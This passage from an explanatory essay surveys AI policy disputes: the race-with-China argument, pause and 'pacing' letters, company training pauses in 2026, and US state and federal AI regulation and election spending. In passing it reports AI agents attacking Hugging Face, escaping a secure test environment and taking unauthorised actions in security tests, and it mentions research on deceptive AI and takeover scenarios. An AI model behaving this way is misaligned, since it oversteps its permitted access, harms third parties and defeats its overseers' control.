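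The case for racing also depends on China not attacking as it loses. Yet Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, since a country that fears permanent defeat might attack its rival's data centres while it still can.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept many of Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is not in America's interest. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. They then change two of the payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs.

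| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the two changes | 3 | 1 |

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving alignment would remove only one of these, a takeover by an AI with bad goals. Someone could still misuse an obedient AI, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Much safety research would also lose its value in a race, since discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if nobody is willing to stop building it.

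Racing alone is less attractive because a small lead may not bring dominance, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion might also leave no human in control of the winning system.

Even with the new numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, whichever choice the rival makes. Both score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 against 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on another of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claims, that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose China would certainly race if America did, so that racing is worth 1 to America. If China would race with probability h when America holds back, holding back is worth 3(1 − h), which is more than 1 when h is below two-thirds. They intend their numbers only as a ranking, so two-thirds is not an estimate, but the calculation shows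 that the better choice depends on how much American restraint would reduce the chance of China racing.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a race could be avoided, because they saw no real race yet. They said governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and they cited a study that found no good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Aschenbrenner could reply that he never said China was already racing. He expected it to start once AI became impressive enough, whatever America did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They would try to prevent that situation with agreements that each side can verify and enforce, and perhaps with threats to sabotage a reckless project, though they admit that such threats could lead to war.

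Aschenbrenner calls alignment unsolved but solvable. Other risk advocates questioned whether it is as easy as he thinks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, wrote that sharing this optimism would change many of his own conclusions, and that Aschenbrenner would change his if he were pessimistic enough. The difficulty matters because six months of extra safety work is valuable if the problem needs six months, but nearly worthless if it needs twenty years. Mowshowitz was also "far less hopeless" about the alternatives to racing.

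*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb and asked which difficult step America could stop China from repeating. It ruled out the software that turns models into agents, because the author's start-up had built a good version with a few engineers in a few months.

### The forecasts so far

Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Data was one obvious weakness, because companies had already trained models on much of the useful text on the internet. Aschenbrenner admitted there was "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but he expected researchers to get round the shortage, for example by letting models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes.

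| Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms many graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Correct, and too cautious about mathematics |
| Models reason for longer and work as agents | Correct |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Undecided, but AI is already speeding up AI research |
| A frightening demonstration, perhaps autonomous hacking | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
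| Leading companies merge into a government project between late 2026 and 2028 | Not yet, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 |

The technical forecasts have done well, and sceptics who expected progress to stall in 2024 were wrong. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's dated predictions, also found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He had expected the US government to lock down AI as the technology grew more powerful, but the government loosened export controls and companies made commercial deals abroad. According to the scorecard, research on deceptive behaviour in AI had also weakened his optimism about safety.

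This uneven record matters because the conclusion about racing depends on the political premises. Someone can be right about how fast models improve and still be wrong about what China will do or whether a treaty could work. But Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project has not passed, and he said that Washington would move slowly at first and then all at once.

The essay may also have made its own predictions more likely. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took up the idea of a national project, though it called for safeguards to stop any one person or group from controlling the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted a similar race in the scenario *AI 2027* but did not recommend one.

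### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness in 2024 to invest in companies he expected to profit from AI. He had already borrowed money to buy Nvidia shares in early 2023, according to the essay. On July 23, 2026, Pucker reported in *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* that a personality cult had grown up around him on Wall Street.

A week later the fund had lost most of its value. It had gained more than 1,000% since it began and held $45 billion in assets at its peak, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), but it had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%. If that means four dollars of assets for every dollar of investors' money, a 25% fall in prices would wipe the investors out. When semiconductor shares fell, lenders demanded their money, and the fund had to sell its leveraged shares to the investment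 firm Citadel at a discount, which left it with about $10 billion.

By August the fund had made a new $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that Aschenbrenner was considering borrowing again and wanted to hire a chief risk officer. The fund still managed more than $10 billion, including a roughly $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

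The collapse is little evidence about whether his forecast was right, because a temporary fall can ruin an investor who borrows heavily. But it does show that being right about the long-term trend is not enough without a margin for error, and he had argued much the same about the race with China. The fund also gives him a financial interest in the huge data centres that the essay recommends, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but not to reject them.

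### One outlook or a further premise

If China dropped out of the race, or if inspectors could reliably verify a treaty, Aschenbrenner would lose his main reason to hurry. He would still believe that AI could soon improve itself and that nobody knows how to control the result, and those beliefs would bring him close to the risk advocates who want a pause. Verdon would still want to go faster, and he would hate The Project because what he fears most is an alliance between the government and the largest AI companies.

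So the same forecast can support opposed programmes. Here, the disagreement is about foreign governments and treaties, not about whether superintelligence will turn out well.

Torres could also find support in the essay. Aschenbrenner came from the same network as many risk advocates, and his final paragraph assumes that "Soon, the AIs will be running the world". An ordinary official who wanted to beat China would be unlikely to write that. But Aschenbrenner does not argue for replacing humanity or filling the galaxies with digital minds. He says he wants democracies to win because he does not know which values are right and trusts free societies to correct their mistakes.

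## The dispute over pausing AI development

Aschenbrenner wanted America to race first and use part of its lead for safety later. Many risk advocates want everyone to slow down well before then, while most accelerationists think a pause would do more harm than good. Such opposite demands on governments and companies suggest that the two camps differ in more than mood. But proposals range from a six-month pause on larger models to a worldwide ban, and many who signed one refused to support another.

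### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose it if companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had recently written that the leading developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased computing power, to which the letter replied, "That point is now." The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

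More than 31,000 people signed the letter. The Decoder listed Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, among the signatories. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, so people could sign it without expecting superintelligence. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that month that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely.

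No leading company paused. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, the signatories included Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The last three, all company leaders, had not signed the pause letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that the May statement put more emphasis on existential risk but did not call for restrictions. Signing it therefore did not commit a company to any action.

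Amodei later gave a better reason for the difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone can consistently believe that a danger is serious and that it is too early to slow down. The second belief was also convenient for a company that was raising money to train larger models.

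Accelerationists disliked both texts. Asparouhova reported in The New Atlantis that they found it strange and disheartening to see technologists so timid about their own work. She suspected that some of the companies wanted to win favour with regulators.

### The book and the call for a prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a complete stop in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They say that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. In the same way, an AI might learn to want something that only resembled its training goal. The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually kills everyone.

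A six-month pause makes little sense on this argument, because it would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which international inspectors would monitor even small collections of advanced chips. They suggest a limit of about eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country built an illegal data centre and ignored every warning, they think other countries should be ready to destroy it.

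Many other risk advocates think the book is far too certain. Soares himself later said that some experts see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilisation, while others put it at 90% or more. But he thought even a risk in the lower range would be enough to close a bridge.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories did not have to believe that disaster was nearly certain. The statement eventually received more than 134,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The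 heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, since the prohibition would have covered what their companies were trying to build.

### From pausing to "pacing"

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The following month, a week after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

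The open letter asked for a way to slow or pause AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction was why so many people signed. Within a day, 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By one rough count, about a tenth of Anthropic's employees and a thirtieth of OpenAI's signed. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

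The signatories disagreed about what they might eventually need. Some of their comments survive in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal" without international controls. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI deliberately could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting hurriedly in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

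Soares welcomed the statement as progress but objected to its tone. He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this was clearer, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. Other critics had more basic objections. The AI Daily Brief reported accusations of regulatory capture and naivety about China, and asked why the companies needed Washington's help to stop work they could stop themselves.

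On September 12 Amodei went further and asked companies to start slowing down. He was worried that AI was already speeding up AI research, and that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed placing outside inspectors inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached the most dangerous level could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

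Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had suggested a temporary global pause in June, which seems inconsistent with his statement unless he meant only pauses that some countries would ignore.

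The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but he objected to Anthropic being the one to call for a slowdown. He pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on every company's speed can benefit the one in the lead.

The table shows that knowing who signed one text does little to predict who signed the next. Only employees of AI companies could sign the July 2026 statement.

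| Person | Six-month pause, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Musk | Yes | No | No | No, but he welcomed Amodei's September plan |
| Altman | No | Yes | No | No, but his company endorsed it |
| Amodei | No | Yes | No | Yes |

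### The case against a pause

Accelerationists' most direct argument against a pause is that people will die waiting for cures. Andreessen has called such deaths a form of murder, and Amodei also feels the force of the argument because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The harm from a delay depends on who counts, how much danger the extra time removes, and what stops. The 2023 letter would have left existing models in use, and Mowshowitz wants any slowdown to leave drug discovery alone. A pause in training larger models would delay some cures, but researchers could keep looking for others with the models they had.

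A second argument is that China would keep developing AI even if the United States paused. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) recounted in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a joint pause that both countries can verify, which is what most risk advocates ask for. However, the July signatories themselves said that the tools for verifying a joint pause do not exist yet. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than allowing inspectors into each other's data centres.

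Opponents also worry about who would enforce a pause. Verdon fears an alliance of government and large companies, and some supporters of pacing share this fear. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the July statement but warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI added that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders never see. Both concluded that governments should design the rules carefully and in advance, though someone who distrusts governments more might conclude that they should not have this power at all.

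The most technical argument is that chips pile up during a pause. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and that the largest training run always uses the same share of it. Without a pause, the largest run grows from 1 unit to 2, then 4, then 8 over three years. If governments forbid larger runs for the first two years and then lift the limit, a company can go straight from 1 to 8 in the third. The largest run reaches the same size at the same time, but in one jump, and without anyone having studied the models in between. OpenAI had made a version of this argument in the statement that the pause letter quoted, saying that an earlier start might mean slower and safer progress.

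The jump happens only if companies keep buying chips during the pause and governments remove the limit all at once. If governments instead let the largest training run double once a year after the pause, it would stay two years behind where it would have been without the pause. But better algorithms could also accumulate, and inspectors would find these much harder to count than chips.

Chips would not have to sit idle during a pause. In one example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Companies would log what every chip was doing, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think the simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Their plan answers the complaint about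 waste but doesn't remove the danger of a sudden jump, because a company could move the same chips back to research when the agreement ended.

### What the companies did in 2026

In August OpenAI announced a pause of its own. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, models that have already learned from text learn by trial and error. OpenAI paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's own "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Under the new rules, staff had to pause a model's activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about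 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without a treaty, but they are much weaker evidence that it could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

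Companies that try to stop together may have a legal problem. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the case rests largely on Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreeing with Amodei's essay on September 12, the day he published it. Publicly agreeing with an essay falls well short of making a contract, and Amodei had written that the companies would need the government's help to coordinate lawfully.

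The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, so they were not accelerationists in any simple sense. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used the risk advocates' fear to argue against the remedy they proposed, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

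That same weekend, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again, and the company paused training for a second time, Fortune reported.

In November Pachocki suggested a way to make such decisions less ad hoc. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company would promise to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI before training a model whose loss fell below a certain level.

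In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4. Laboratories rarely publish their loss curves, but he published Anthropic's and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August. A company could keep its loss fixed and still use that stage to train a model to be much better at hacking.

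### Whether a pause only postpones a shared goal

Torres and other defenders of the one-ideology claim have a good reply, which is that nearly every proposal to stop AI development includes a promise to resume it. The 2023 letter ended with the prospect of a "long AI summer". The July 2026 statement began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Even the prohibition proposed in October 2025 has conditions under which governments would lift it, and MIRI, which wants the strictest treaty, has written that never building smarter-than-human machines would be tragic. On this reading, the two camps want the same future and disagree about when to pause on the way to it.

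One of the July signatories fits this reading closely. The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed even though he opposes stopping AI and hopes for a galaxy shared with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". He promised his "accelerationist followers" that he would fight any attempt to make the pause permanent. Altman and Amodei also seem to want to reach superintelligence in an orderly way, not to avoid it.

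But postponement is a significant difference. If a ban lasts fifty years, most of today's adults will die before seeing the benefits accelerationists promise. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence only if it can be built safely, which may never be possible. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Yudkowsky and Soares would keep their ban for as long as alignment remained unsolved. Most accelerationists do not say what they would do if alignment proved impossible, because they do not expect it to.

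The reply is weakest for people who do not want superintelligence on any terms. Torres, for example, wants a permanent ban, and some of the AI experts in Field's survey said that nobody should ever build AGI. They can sign the same petition as Yudkowsky because a permanent ban and a very long one would begin with the same law. Under the Superintelligence Statement, the prohibition could even become permanent, because the public might never agree to lift it.

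The claim that doomers and accelerationists share a destination fits some of the people who lead the campaigns and companies much better than it fits the 134,000 who signed the statement. A survey could measure how much better by asking the signatories whether they would want superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe. Many of the religious leaders and populists among them would probably say no.

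The Future of Life Institute has moved closer to their position. In March 2026 it released a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", whose supporters demand that AI serve humanity, "not the reverse", and reject a future in which machines replace people in more and more roles. Someone who sees humanity as a bootloader for its successors could accept a six-month pause but not the declaration's demands.

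## The disputes over regulation and open weights

Unlike a letter in favour of safer AI, a law has to specify which companies it covers and what happens to those that break it. California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to write such a law for catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024.

### What SB 1047 required

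The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on essential infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Serious crimes committed by a poorly supervised AI also counted if they caused mass casualties or that much damage.

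Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a plan for testing whether it could cause these harms. The developer then had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

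In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the bill's requirements as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That is a fair summary except for the ban on risky releases, which would have let the state overrule a company's own judgement.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three groups sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is one of the risk advocates' organizations. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action worked on economic policy. Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell, Vitalik Buterin and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Elon Musk did too, although his company xAI was training models of the size the bill covered.

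The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations led the opposition. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz joined them, along with Yann LeCun and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. People who worried mainly about present harms had less reason to be enthusiastic, since the bill did nothing about software that wrongly denies someone a job or a welfare payment.

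The state Senate passed the first version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry before the next votes. By late August, the Assembly had passed an amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate had approved it by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought that a law covering only the largest models might give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in risky settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data.

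An AI ethics researcher could have made that last complaint, although the veto gave accelerationists the result they wanted. The objection about size also has some merit. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner estimated, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 could match one trained with 10²⁶ in 2024, but the bill would not cover the newer model. The committee had foreseen part of this problem, and its amendments let regulators change the computing threshold starting in 2027. But only the legislature could lower the $100 million limit, so the bill would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that.

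The sponsors of SB 1047 called Governor Newsom's veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored. The table shows the New York law with the amendments that the governor and legislators agreed to make.

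| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Companies with models over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
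| Compulsory yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, with a ban on risky releases and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the Californian text. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and a new office to enforce the law, but gave up the ban and accepted a maximum fine of $3 million. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover.

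Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act. So the companies accepted a duty to describe their precautions once legislators had removed the power to judge whether they were good enough. Risk advocates got less than they wanted, but the laws give outsiders a written promise to hold a company to. In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent AI audits, one of the ideas he had rejected along with SB 1047.

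### The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

Accelerationists would rather have one set of national rules that overrides state laws, an approach called federal preemption. Their best argument is that a start-up selling software across the country cannot easily follow fifty different laws, so the strictest state may set the rules for everyone. But Congress had not passed a national law on AI safety, so barring state laws first would have left companies with almost no safety rules.

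In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Dario Amodei and the AI Now Institute have little in common, but both opposed it. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order. On December 11, 2025, he directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

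Many risk advocates want a powerful national or international regulator, and turned to the states because Washington had not acted. Newsom likewise wrote in his veto letter that a California-only approach might be justified without federal action. The disagreement over preemption is therefore mostly about how strict the national rules would be.

### The federal testing framework of June 2026

In June 2026 the same administration issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government test their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

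*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the result works like a licensing system. If so, an administration that came to power with accelerationists' support went further than California's SB 1047 would have. The bill left "unreasonable risk" undefined, but it listed the critical harms in advance, and the state would have had to go to court to enforce it.

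This outcome should trouble people on both sides. It gives risk advocates the early testing they have asked for, but outsiders cannot tell how good the tests are. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials would not disclose how the framework works. Accelerationists such as Verdon have long feared a close and secretive relationship between the government and the largest AI companies, and this is at least a step towards one.

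### Whether safety groups want to capture the regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025, in reply to Jack Clark's essay about his reluctant fears of AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

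The record fits Sacks's theory only in part. OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, which they should have supported if large companies wanted to use it against small ones. A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Companies were more willing to support laws that mostly required what they already did. The Assembly committee had defended SB 1047 on the grounds that its risk assessments resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. Complying with such a law costs a large company little and may help it look responsible.

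The charge of self-interest also applies to the venture capitalists who make it, since they profit when the companies they own face fewer rules. The charge cannot explain why an actors' union or a youth group supported SB 1047.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Both sides then took the argument to the congressional elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and campaigned for light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

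Public First started a few months later to oppose it and ask for stronger safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that nobody spent the money on elections. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves it more of its remaining money for campaigns. Public First Action put more than $3 million behind Wiener when he ran for Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

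AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him.

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future showed that it could help defeat a legislator who wrote an AI law, but it did not get a friendlier one in his place. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act, yet its president helped pay for the campaign against one of the law's sponsors.

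The networks became more careful after that. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that most of the networks' television and online advertisements did not discuss AI.

The results on November 3 were bad for Leading the Future. Among competitive races, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan counted $4.8 million of the network's money in that race, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put AI spending there at nearly $4.1 million.

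| Race | Who spent what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| California 11th | Public First Action: over $3 million for Wiener | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
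| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |

Public First called election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The evidence for that is mixed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans lost, whichever AI network had supported them, and Public First itself had backed Marques. Voters who never saw an advertisement about AI are also unlikely to have been voting on it.

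Other results are better evidence of public opinion. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists, did campaign openly on AI, and it backed Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan. El-Sayed wants a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, but he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

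Wiener won the seat that Pelosi had held for decades. She had opposed SB 1047 and, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026), endorsed his opponent. He now wants a strong federal regulator, compulsory testing and a "kill switch", and has praised a proposal by Khanna, who had also opposed SB 1047. After a METR report on how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's progress, he told MIT Technology Review, "We need to slow this down." But he will have little seniority, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, doubted how much influence a new member could have, even in a majority that seems ready to regulate.

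### Why open weights divide people differently

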